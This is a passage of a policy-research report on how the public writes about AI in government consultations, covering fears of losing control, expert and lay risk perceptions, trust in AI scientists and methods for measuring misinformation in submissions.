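The available rankings suggest that fears of losing control are much rarer in submissions than fears about work and copying. Rebellion narratives must be rarer still, since they are only one part of the loss-of-control category. The American and Canadian files are public, so a reader could estimate how rare these narratives are from a random sample. If the true share were p, the chance of finding none in 600 submissions would be (1 − p)^600. This equals 5% when p is about 0.5%, so a reader who found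 none could be 95% confident that fewer than one submission in 200 contains such a story.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest why the number might be low. They argue that people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth, and can't see themselves in a story about extinction. They say people worry more about lost work, damaged relationships or mental health. But they studied campaign messages, and people who write to governments may be less easily put off.

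### Fiction, the press and the people who build AI

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, point out that the word "robot" was first recorded in a play in which robots rebel against humanity. The play was Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920). Other stories show people slowly becoming dependent on machines. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, cite E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) and the more recent film *WALL-E* as depictions of a future in which people have lost their agency.

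Newspapers have spread the fear too. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a study of three decades of the New York Times, found that the share of AI articles expressing a fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Links between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's coverage peaked in the early 1990s, so the later growth of the fear probably owed more to events and researchers' statements than to films. Even after the release of ChatGPT, the subject did not dominate everywhere. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) classified 74 Swedish press articles, 9 of them mainly under risk, 16 under ethics and 10 under regulation.

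AI researchers and developers have become a major source of these fears. Over a third of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In March 2023, leading academics and executives signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. A statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed in May. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the statement's signatories, along with the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

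Davis quoted its wording to the White House to show that the idea was not as strange as it might seem, and a witness quoted it to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada. Private fears can also start with what experts say. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) quotes a chatbot user who describes being "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk. Officials who receive letters expressing this fear shouldn't assume it comes from films.

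*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) sorted the views of influential people in AI, as reported by Time magazine, into five themes, none of which was a machine revolt. Four were fears about lost employment (13 mentions), privacy (12), irresponsible use (11) and global conflict (8). The fifth was a hope for more innovation.

Many people say they are worried about extinction when asked about it directly. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the extinction statement, though only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did a year later. Anthis and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples of American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. Pauketat and colleagues add that 48% agreed in 2023 that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

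People's sense that AI threatens them and others also grew between 2021 and 2023. During that time, a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two surveys aren't enough to separate the effects of these events. The figures are also more than three years old, and they don't show which of the four framings people had in mind.

Many Americans agree that AI could end humanity when a pollster suggests it, but few seem to bring it up in their own words when they respond to government consultations. Writing a letter takes much more effort than agreeing with a statement, so many people may have this fear without feeling it strongly. Or they may see no point in raising it with an agency that asked about audits.

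### Whether humanlike language feeds the fear

Critics of AI companies and journalists often argue that describing software as if it thinks and decides makes people overestimate it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online and analysed answers from 815 who passed a reading test. Most read a seven- or eight-page packet of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, such as the software that picks videos on YouTube. Half of the packets used humanlike wording. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

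Participants rated statements before and after reading, including one that people may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The researchers compared the change in the two groups using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For loss of control, the results favoured no effect for both technologies combined and for recommendation systems alone. They were inconclusive for language models alone, which is an important gap because language models are what most people now mean by AI.

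Another 97 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The change in their fear of losing control was inconclusive. The first result is reliable because participants answered the same question twice. For safety testing and loss of control, however, the researchers asked different questions before and after and had no comparison group, so some of the shift in views on testing could come from the change of questions.

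These participants also described a chatbot in more humanlike terms afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7 and elsewhere call 2.9 weak. If the effect is real, humanlike language in a submission may result from the writer's fear rather than cause it.

The experiment covered only one reading session, so it can't rule out a slow effect from years of headlines that describe AI in human terms, and the participants had all seen such language before. Still, it gives officials little reason to think that replacing "the AI decides" with "the system outputs" in a discussion paper would change how many people write about losing control. The paper's description of the risks would probably matter more.

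In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat and colleagues described an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient, both or neither. Autonomy raised participants' sense of threat more than sentience did. Participants also tended to assume that a sentient AI was autonomous, more than they assumed that an autonomous AI was sentient. Stories about machines with feelings may therefore lead people to believe that the machines also have a will of their own.

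The autonomous description made AI in general seem more threatening but didn't change which policies people supported. The sentient description had inconsistent effects on both. An earlier experiment found that describing a robot as autonomous increased support for halting robotics research, so such descriptions may still affect policy views. Support for strict rules may already be so high that a short description can't raise it much. Either way, officials can't assume that someone who writes a frightened submission wants a stricter law than someone who writes a calm one.

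### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often object that talk of extinction distracts people from discrimination, lost work and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of present harm or a benefit, then asked how much various dangers worried them.

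The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, arguing that one worry about AI usually adds to another.

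The experiments are large and the result is clear, but they measure how readers feel after seeing a few headlines. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but regulators have limited staff and parliaments have limited time. Officials who spend a year on rules for superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at everything) can't spend that year on tenant screening. Finding out whether talk of extinction displaces other work inside government would require data on agendas and budgets rather than survey responses.

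### Do rebellion stories mislead regulators?

The main argument that stories of AI rebellion mislead regulators is that they point to the wrong remedy. A regulator who pictures a resentful machine will look for signs of feelings or hostility and may miss a system that does damage while following its instructions. The public seems prone to the same mistake. In a 2023 survey, more Americans supported banning sentient AI than banning AI smarter than humans, though an AI can be hard to stop even if it has no feelings.

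Officials don't have to take their remedy from stories of AI rebellion, and these stories mislead them only if they read nothing else in the file. METR's submission, for example, asked for standards for measuring specific abilities, including long-running autonomous work and subversion of human control. A regulator can test for these abilities without deciding whether a machine has a will.

A second argument is about who benefits from warnings of AI rebellion. An essay in Flux, an online magazine, argues that there is no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI with hostile intent. It suggests that the people who build and profit from AI lead the warnings because pointing to a hypothetical threat is easier for them than dealing with present harms.

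The objection that AI has no hostile intent works against the rebellion narrative, but not against the fear that an AI will pursue an unintended goal, which requires no hostility. "Predicting the next word" also doesn't describe very well what AI agents now do when they carry out long tasks on a computer. The argument that warnings about AI serve the companies building it fits the 2023 extinction statement better than the 2025 consultation. IFP found that leading AI developers tended to avoid discussing evidence of risks in their responses on the AI Action Plan, and Carvão and colleagues found little advocacy for safety in the industry apart from Anthropic's. ControlAI argued that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build, a position that goes against the interests of the companies racing to build it.

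The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggested that reading alarming articles about AI catastrophe made little or no difference to how much participants blamed developers for harm. This is evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe leads people to hold companies less responsible.

The opposite argument is that rebellion stories express a sound worry in terms taken from fiction. Someone who writes that the machines will take over may lack the vocabulary to ask whether people will be able to switch a system off, and whether anyone has checked. Specialists take that question seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gathered the judgements of 272 experts, dangerous AI capabilities ranked among the most important risks. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Existing rules may also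 fail to address this worry. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that regulators handle issues such as privacy and consumer safety piecemeal and do not treat AI as an existential threat.

The experts' answers support concern about powerful AI in general more than they support stories about machines that rebel. Their definition of catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. Their top risks also included weapons, cyberattacks and the centralisation of power, which mostly involve people using AI against other people. Officials can also read public comments too generously. If they treat every remark about killer robots as a considered view on AI alignment, their count will show more technical concern than people expressed.

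The argument that rebellion stories express a sound worry is the stronger one, provided officials count the stories separately from interpreting them. Coders should record a rebellion story as a rebellion story. Policy drafters can then infer that the writer wants people to stay in charge, and use submissions like METR's to find ways to check whether people are. If the writer also makes a specific request, such as an off switch that a human operator can always reach, officials should answer it on its merits, even if it follows a sentence about robots wiping out humanity.

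## Why lay people and experts rank AI risks differently

The public usually sees more danger and less benefit in AI than AI researchers do. Officials who receive submissions from both groups need to know why. The public may have some facts wrong, or it may care about things that researchers leave out. Psychologists have studied similar disagreements about nuclear power, pesticides and other technologies since the 1970s, and much of the research on attitudes to AI borrows their methods.

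### Dread and unfamiliarity

Technical risk assessments typically multiply the probability of a harmful event by the size of the harm (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018, *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*). Nuclear power looked fairly safe by this measure, but many people opposed it. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tried to find out which qualities of a hazard produce such reactions. In their approach, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on the same scales so that researchers can compare the results.

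The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic group, and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from skiing and vaccinations to handguns. Some rated each item's benefit to society, and others rated the risk of dying from it. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a risk score of 20 meant twice the risk of the lowest item. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be, if at all, to be acceptable.

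Finally, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine traits. Four were about the people exposed to the risk: whether they take it voluntarily, understand it, can avoid death through skill or care, and dread it. The other five were how soon the harm comes, how well science understands the risk, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

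Many of these traits go together. People seldom choose the hazards they cannot control, for example, and they tend to understand new hazards poorly. Factor analysis uses such correlations to replace the nine traits with a few underlying scores. With two factors, a hazard's rating on any trait, measured from that trait's average, is roughly

rating = a × dread + b × unfamiliarity + remainder.

Each hazard has a score for dread and a score for unfamiliarity. Each trait has two weights, a and b, which show how closely it follows dread and unfamiliarity. Software finds the values that best reproduce the correlations between traits, and researchers then name the factors. In the 1978 study, dread covered hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unfamiliarity, which researchers usually call "unknown risk", covered hazards that seemed new, involuntary, poorly understood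 and slow to cause harm. In later studies, lack of control became part of dread.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online in August 2013 and analysed the answers of 75 Americans. The sample was small, but its ranking of the risks was close to the Oregon group's (rank correlation of 0.83). The same two factors emerged, and dread had become more influential.

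The 2013 ratings help explain why people may judge two risks very differently even if both cause the same number of deaths on average. Suppose that cars in one region kill 30 people a year, one at a time. An air route has a one-in-ten chance each year of a crash that kills 300. The expected number of deaths is 30 a year in both cases, but participants rated the two kinds of transport like this:

| Trait, from 1 to 7 | Commercial aviation | Motor vehicles |
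|---|---|---|
| Kills many people at once | 6.00 | 4.10 |
| People dread it | 4.49 | 2.56 |
| People can control the risk | 2.68 | 4.41 |
| Old and familiar | 5.47 | 5.70 |
| Involuntary | 2.88 | 3.04 |

Cars and planes are about equally familiar, so they differ almost entirely in how much people dread them. Although people dread planes more, participants gave cars a higher score for the overall risk of dying (50, against 34 for planes), presumably because they knew that road deaths are far more common. Those who had judged risk also wanted cars to be about eight times safer but would have accepted slightly riskier planes.

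People who consider something dangerous do not always want the government to act. Handguns had the highest risk score, 77, but on average participants found the current level of risk from them roughly acceptable. In 1978, people wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest, but by 2013 that link was no longer statistically significant.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) describes AI as typically new and hard to control, which suggests high scores on both factors. But "AI" covers applications from film recommendations to weapons, so a single score for all of them would mean little.

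### What the German public and AI researchers expect

For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University surveyed 1,100 people who resembled the German population in age, gender, education and region. The survey covered 71 specific developments that AI might bring within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

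*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) then compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral.

| Average over all statements | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +13 | +25 |
| Risk | +35 | +19 |
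| Benefit | −5 | +15 |
| Overall value | −20 | −4 |

The experts were more positive than the public, but their overall view was close to neutral. Like the public, they considered the developments more risky than safe.

The averages hide large differences between statements. In the following table, each pair gives the public's rating first and the experts' second.

| Statement about AI in ten years | Likelihood | Risk | Overall value |
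|---|---|---|---|
| Acts according to moral concepts | −32 / +11 | +34 / +6 | −14 / +46 |
| Drives cars by itself | +69 / +60 | +36 / −11 | +4 / +50 |
| Decides on medical treatments | +30 / +47 | +46 / +13 | −15 / +39 |
| Decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | +25 / +55 | +58 / +56 | −46 / −22 |
| Favours certain groups of people | +13 / +67 | +38 / +62 | −33 / −59 |
| Supervises our behaviour in public | +55 / +71 | +46 / +62 | −22 / −51 |
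| Escapes human control | +18 / −24 | +57 / +44 | −46 / −51 |
| Destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | +42 / +31 | −43 / −81 |

The public and experts disagreed most about the value of AI that acts morally (a gap of 60 points) and AI that makes society more sustainable (58 points). When judging likelihood, they differed most on whether AI would become humorous, which experts expected and the public did not, and whether it would destroy humanity. The public thought AI was more likely than not to escape human control, while experts thought this unlikely.

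Experts saw more risk than the public in several uses of AI, including surveillance of public behaviour, favouritism towards certain groups and automated news writing. Similarly, in the American consultations, discrimination was a more prominent concern for charities than for individuals. Officials who assume that experts always worry less than the public may overlook the harms that experts take most seriously.

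Some of the ratings are hard to accept at face value. The public gave the destruction of humanity a value of −43, though few people can believe it would be only moderately bad. Some respondents probably misread the question, answered carelessly or refused to take the idea seriously. The paper's text also reports that the public rated this statement more negatively than experts did, but the ratings show the opposite.

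The expert results are also imprecise. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so each statement had about 25 expert ratings. Because the answers varied so much, each statement's average has a margin of error of around 25 points, and only the largest gaps on single statements are reliable. In addition, 62 of the 119 experts described themselves as only well informed about AI or as having basic knowledge of it.

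Age may also explain part of the gap. Older Germans saw more risk in AI, and the median age was 51 for the public and 36.5 for the experts. The gap in average risk ratings is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). If age affects experts as it affects the public, the age difference would account for about 0.2 standard deviations, or two fifths of the gap. This estimate is rough because older people also report less familiarity with AI.

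### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also calculated how strongly people's ratings of risk and benefit predict the overall value they give AI. The results, in points on the same scale, are

public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit.

Benefits matter more than risks to both groups, but risks matter less to experts than to the public. If a member of the public rates the risk 10 points higher, the benefit must be rated about 5 points higher to keep the value unchanged (10 × 0.36 / 0.70). For an expert, about 3 points are enough. The researchers suggest that risks may matter less to experts because they are familiar with AI.

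These equations compare people by their average ratings of the statements they saw, to show whether those who consider AI riskier in general also think less of it. The researchers also compared the statements themselves, and in that comparison the public and experts look much more alike. Offsetting ten more points of risk takes about 7 more points of benefit for the public and 6 for experts.

When experts compare one use of AI with another, they penalise risk nearly as heavily as the public does. The two groups seem to differ more in how their general sense of AI's risk affects their general opinion of it. Officials shouldn't conclude from the first result that experts would accept a dangerous application that the public would reject.

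### Studies from the United States

A larger American comparison found a similar gap. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The German result is therefore unlikely to be specific to Germany or due to a small sample of experts.

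But experts sometimes see as much risk as the public, or more. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which health experts worried more than the public about smoking and obesity, and other work in which experts and residents of hurricane-prone areas largely agreed. One possible reason for the gap over AI is that people who think AI is useless or dangerous rarely become AI researchers. If so, some of the experts' optimism about AI predates their training in it.

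*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* compared the views of people on Time magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI with those of 330 Americans, a sample matched to the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. The public feared that AI would get out of control, while the people on the list talked more about regulation and saw more benefits. Academics, younger people and non-billionaires on the list had views closer to the public's. Women and people of colour on the list often disagreed with their counterparts in the public sample, so appointing a few prominent members of a group to an advisory panel may not bring in the group's views.

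Some of the contrast could come from how the researchers collected the two sets of views. They asked members of the public directly about their hopes and fears, but for the people on the list, they searched magazine interviews about each person's own work. An inventor who spends an interview explaining an invention may have fears that never come up. The paper also suggests that influential people emphasise regulation to distract from making money out of AI, but such interviews can't establish a motive.

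### Trust

Lay people cannot inspect an AI system, so they have to judge whether the people building it are competent and honest. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) reports how nationally representative samples of American adults rated different kinds of scientists from 1 to 5, with higher scores for better opinions. In February 2025, AI scientists scored not far below scientists in general for competence (3.65 compared with 3.91), but the gap was wider for trustworthiness (2.97 compared with 3.56). Climate scientists had scored 3.62 for trustworthiness in 2023.

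Opinions of AI scientists had not improved significantly since the previous year, although more people had begun using AI. The scientists' lowest score was 2.33, for unintended consequences. Americans thus seem to doubt AI scientists' honesty and caution more than their skill. This is consistent with the short replies about the AI Action Plan in which people accused AI companies of theft.

The survey can't show that distrust causes fear, because people who already fear AI may trust its makers less. But if distrust is an important cause, more technical explanations from developers probably won't reassure many people, and independent inspections might do more.

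Lay people's lack of knowledge about AI seems to be a weak explanation for the difference. Germans who felt better prepared to use AI saw less risk in it, but the correlation was weak (−0.18). Brauner and colleagues also cite a study in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

### Emotion

People who see great benefits in a technology usually see little risk in it, and vice versa, even though a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous. Slovic and others attribute this to the affect heuristic, in which people base both judgements on their general feeling about the technology. In the German survey, the correlation between a person's ratings of risk and benefit was −0.64 for the public but only −0.30 for experts, who may know enough to judge the two separately.

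Some odd answers fit this explanation. The public gave positive risk scores to AI that explains its decisions (+11) and AI that creates many jobs (+29), while experts scored them at −51 and −21. It is hard to see how creating jobs could be a personal danger, so many respondents may have been rating their feelings about AI rather than the specific statement. Others may have rejected the premise, since the public did not expect AI to create many jobs.

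Vivid events can strengthen such feelings, because people tend to think something is more likely if they can easily picture it. In July 2013, an airliner crashed at San Francisco airport, weeks before Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their survey. Their participants rated small and private aircraft two points more catastrophic on a seven-point scale than people had in 1978. The researchers suspect that news coverage contributed, though much else changed in those 35 years. A widely reported AI accident will probably likewise lead to more submissions about that kind of accident, even if it has not become more common.

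### Cultural allegiance

According to anthropologist Mary Douglas and political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's cultural theory of risk, people notice the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society. The theory, as Clahsen and colleagues describe it, sorts social groups by how tightly they bind members together and how many rules they impose. Hierarchical groups have strong bonds and many rules, and individualist groups have weak bonds and few rules. Egalitarian groups have strong bonds but few rules, while fatalist groups have many rules but weak bonds.

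An egalitarian might worry most about an AI data centre that serves distant customers but raises local electricity bills. An individualist might worry more about a licensing office that decides who may build an AI model. Both could support their concerns with accurate facts, but they would choose different facts.

So far there is little evidence that such allegiances shape American views of AI. Walter and colleagues found that political ideology explained 31% of the variation in opinions of climate science in 2023, but 7% for AI science in 2024 and 2% in 2025. Liberals were more positive than conservatives about all three kinds of science in the survey, but the difference was smallest for AI. Left and right are a rough substitute for the four types of group, so a survey that measured the four types directly might find a stronger link.

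The low figures may not last. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, then unfamiliar to most Americans, the law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues gave people balanced information about its risks and benefits. People with different cultural outlooks disagreed more after reading it. If the same happens with AI, better public information could increase disagreement.

### Error or a different idea of risk?

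Stephen Breyer, who later became a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public fear, pressure from Congress and uncertain science lead agencies to spend heavily on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones. He proposed that a small group of career officials, partly insulated from politics, set priorities across agencies.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews draft rules, blames the difference between lay and expert risk rankings on "probability neglect". In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that people stop asking how likely an outcome is when it frightens them enough. He wants cost-benefit analysis to act as a check on such fears, but also leaves room for public debate about values.

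Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study, objects that expected deaths are only one part of risk. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he argued that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts, one that includes legitimate concerns about control, fairness and catastrophe. In *Fear of Democracy*, a 2006 review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and others argued that people's fears often express a view of how society should work, so officials who dismiss such a fear as a mistake are taking sides in a political conflict while appearing neutral.

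The example of driverless cars supports Breyer and Sunstein's view over Slovic's. Suppose that human drivers cause 100 deaths over a given distance and driverless cars cause 60 over the same distance. A government that banned driverless cars because people dread them would allow 40 more deaths. Slovic could reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with software. That is a good reason to require clear liability and public crash reports, but not to accept more deaths.

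The ratings of hiring software support Slovic's view. The German public and the experts rated the personal risk of AI decisions about hiring, promotion and dismissal almost equally, at +58 and +56. They disagreed about whether the software is worth having. The public rated the benefit of such decisions at −30, compared with −2 for experts, and gave them a much lower overall value. An insulated regulator who took the experts as a guide would therefore find no exaggerated risk to correct.

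Average error rates can also hide whether errors fall repeatedly on the same applicants. Suppose a suitable applicant applies to ten employers, and each manager independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. She can expect one wrong rejection, and the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same software, with the same 10% error rate, and it makes the same decision each time, she can still expect one wrong rejection on average, but she has a 10% chance of being rejected by all ten. Someone who fears this understands the probabilities. Cost-benefit analysis could take this risk into account if officials considered who suffers the errors as well as how many there are.

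Kahan's theory would predict that the public splits over hiring software, with egalitarians stressing discrimination and individualists stressing employers' freedom to choose their tools. Brauner and colleagues did not measure these outlooks. The weak effect of ideology in the American survey suggests that cultural differences are not yet a major reason people disagree about AI. Such differences would explain why experts as a group differ from the public only if experts hold different values.

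Neither side has an easy answer on losing control of AI. Sunstein's warning applies to a submission that would justify any rule, however costly, just because extinction would be terrible. But officials insulated from the public have no records from which to calculate the probability of losing control, whereas they do for road deaths. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 109 papers on rare disasters and found that past frequency is often a poor guide to them. Individuals tend to either overestimate such events or dismiss them. Institutions prioritise short-term risks and put off preparing for rare ones, so insulating officials from the public could make this neglect worse.

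Breyer's proposal also relies on officials who would specialise in comparing risks and the cost of reducing them, whereas the experts in the German survey were AI researchers. AI researchers know how the systems work, but they may know little about labour markets or policing, and they have a professional interest in the technology. Officials should consider their lower ratings of risk, but not use them to measure how wrong the public is.

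An official can tell a factual dispute from a conflict of values by asking what evidence would answer a respondent's objection. Good crash data might satisfy someone who thinks driverless cars kill more people than human drivers do, but no error rate would be low enough to satisfy someone who believes only a person should be allowed to fire another person.

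## Judging how often submissions are misinformed

A factual claim in a submission is misinformed if it can be checked and contradicts the evidence available when the submission was written. Someone who dreads a risk that researchers consider small is not necessarily misinformed, because people can rank risks differently without getting any facts wrong.

No one appears to have published a rate of misinformed claims in submissions on AI, so officials who say that most or hardly any of these submissions are misinformed are guessing. They could measure the rate, but the work would be slow.

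### Which claims a checker can check

The checker first splits each submission into separate claims and sorts them. The claims in this table are invented.

| Claim | Kind | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| "Companies should ask me before they train AI on my drawings." | Value judgement | Sets it aside |
| "By 2035 AI will have taken half of all office jobs." | Forecast | Sets it aside |
| "People can always switch off an AI that misbehaves." | Question that experts dispute | Sets it aside |
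| "I lost most of my clients last year because of image generators." | Personal report | Asks for records, and otherwise marks it unverified |
| "ChatGPT picks its answers from a list that staff wrote in advance." | Checkable fact | Compares it with technical descriptions |
| "The draft law in this consultation bans open-source AI." | Checkable fact | Reads the draft |

One sentence can contain several kinds of claim. For example, "AI will ruin illustrators, because it is already legal everywhere to copy their work" combines a forecast with a statement about the law, and the checker can test only the statement about the law. Personal reports need particular care, because a lack of public evidence that an illustrator lost her clients doesn't mean her report is false.

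Counting disputed claims as errors can badly inflate the rate. *Response to the Netflix Docuseries “Big Vape”*, a study of YouTube comments about the e-cigarette maker Juul, often found articles both supporting and contradicting a health claim. It coded such claims as misinformation because scientists had not reached a consensus. Under that rule, two people who took opposite sides of an open question would both be counted as misinformed.

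The checker then compares the remaining claims with evidence from the time of the submission and records the sources used. Two people should do all of this independently, preferably without seeing who wrote each text. They should report how often they agreed on what the claims were, which ones were checkable and which were false, with a separate figure for each. A single figure would hide cases where they agreed that a statement was false but disagreed about whether the writer meant it as a fact.

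### How the rate depends on what is counted

Suppose two checkers read 100 submissions and find 300 claims. They agree that 120 of these are checkable and that 24 of the 120 are false. The false claims come from 15 submissions.

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all claims is false? | 24 / 300 | 8% |
| What share of checkable claims is false? | 24 / 120 | 20% |
| What share of submissions contains a false claim? | 15 / 100 | 15% |

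All three rates are correct, but people could quote the 20% to criticize the public or the 8% to defend it, so a report should give the counts as well as the percentage. The share of checkable claims that are wrong is the most useful rate for judging how reliable people are about facts. The share of all claims that are wrong falls whenever people write more about their values, even if they make just as many factual errors.

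Measuring the share of submissions that contain at least one false claim is unfair to people who write at length. If each checkable claim has a 20% chance of being false, independently of the others, a letter with one such claim has a 20% chance of containing an error. A report with ten has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10), although its author is just as careful.

Campaigns can distort this rate even more. If 900 of 1,000 submissions are copies of a campaign letter that contains one false claim, and 15 of the other 100 also contain errors, then 91.5% of submissions contain an error. Among the 101 distinct texts, only 16 do, or about 16%. Both figures are worth reporting because the first shows how many people signed a false statement and the second shows how many authors wrote one.

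A weekly survey about COVID-19 in St. Louis shows the same problem. Health researchers asked a panel of residents what they had heard, and *iHeard STL* reports 1,449 open-ended answers and 1,136 assessable claims, of which 505 were misinformation. That is 44% of the claims but 35% of the answers. Neither figure measures how misinformed the residents were, because they were reporting what they had heard, not necessarily what they believed. Submissions raise the same difficulty when a writer mentions a rumour to ask the government about it.

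### Accuracy studies of other consultations

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 13.6 million claims from comments on US regulations between 2016 and 2026. When people checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps, they found 95% accurate. But the researchers studied which parts of a rule people discussed and how agencies replied, rather than whether the claims were true. They counted any specific statement about an existing or possible provision as a claim, which would include many opinions and requests.

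The closest study of comments from ordinary people is about vaccines. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments before its advisers discussed authorising a COVID-19 vaccine for children aged 5 to 11. *COVID-19 pediatric vaccine authorization, FDA authority, and individual misperception of risk* (Sax and Doran, 2024) analysed a random sample of 1,448 comments, of which 1,423 opposed authorisation. Of those opposing comments, 40% suggested that the vaccine was riskier than the disease or that the disease was no risk to children, and 61% called the vaccine experimental or said that too little was known about it.

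The percentages don't measure how many comments were wrong, though Sax and Doran interpret these answers as signs that people misperceived the risk. One comment stated that children were more likely to die from the vaccine than from COVID-19, which a checker could test and reject. Another said there were no adequate long-term safety studies, which was at least defensible in October 2021, when few young children had received the vaccine. The label for missing information also covered all five comments that supported authorisation, including one that asked the FDA to go ahead if the data showed the vaccine was safe and effective.

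Many of the comments objected to a vaccine mandate, although the FDA was not proposing one and has no power to impose one on children. Opposing mandates is a value judgement, but saying that the FDA was about to introduce one would be a factual error about the consultation. Officials can prevent some of these errors by stating clearly what they are deciding.

At least two assistants coded each comment, and they agreed on 83% to 94% of decisions, depending on the question. The highest figure, for whether a comment supported authorisation, is weaker evidence of reliable coding than it seems, because nearly all the comments opposed authorisation and the assistants would agree about 97% of the time by chance.

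*Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021) examined how food industry associations used evidence in 26 submissions to the World Health Organization. It found 114 factual claims about the effects of regulation and its alternatives. Only 56 cited a source that the researchers could identify. Only six relied on independent, peer-reviewed research, and all six misrepresented it to some degree.

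One association wrote that a tax on sugary drinks in Berkeley, California, had led people to consume more calories. It relied on what people in a study said they drank and left out the same study's sales data, which showed that sales of taxed drinks fell by 9.6% and water sales rose by 15.6%. A reader without access to the study could not have noticed the omission.

The result could be reported as 100% of the claims that cited independent, peer-reviewed research or as 5% of all factual claims (6 of 114). Neither figure is the share of claims that were false, because Lauber and colleagues tested whether claims matched their sources. A claim can misquote a study, or cite nothing, and still be true. All six claims came from one association, so they provide little evidence about the others.

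*Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) applied a similar check to a British consultation on plain cigarette packs. It found 28 misleading quotations in 15 pages by British American Tobacco and 13 in 26 pages by Japan Tobacco International. For example, British American Tobacco cited a survey in which no smoker gave packaging as a main reason for quitting, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer. *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’* (Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2014) assessed 74 pieces of evidence that tobacco companies cited in the same consultation and rated their quality as poor.

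These studies covered only industries with a strong interest in avoiding regulation, so they can't show whether companies are less accurate than charities or individuals. They do show that submissions with footnotes can still be inaccurate. Tran and colleagues' count of citations in comments on AI therefore shows who cites evidence, but not whether they represent it correctly.

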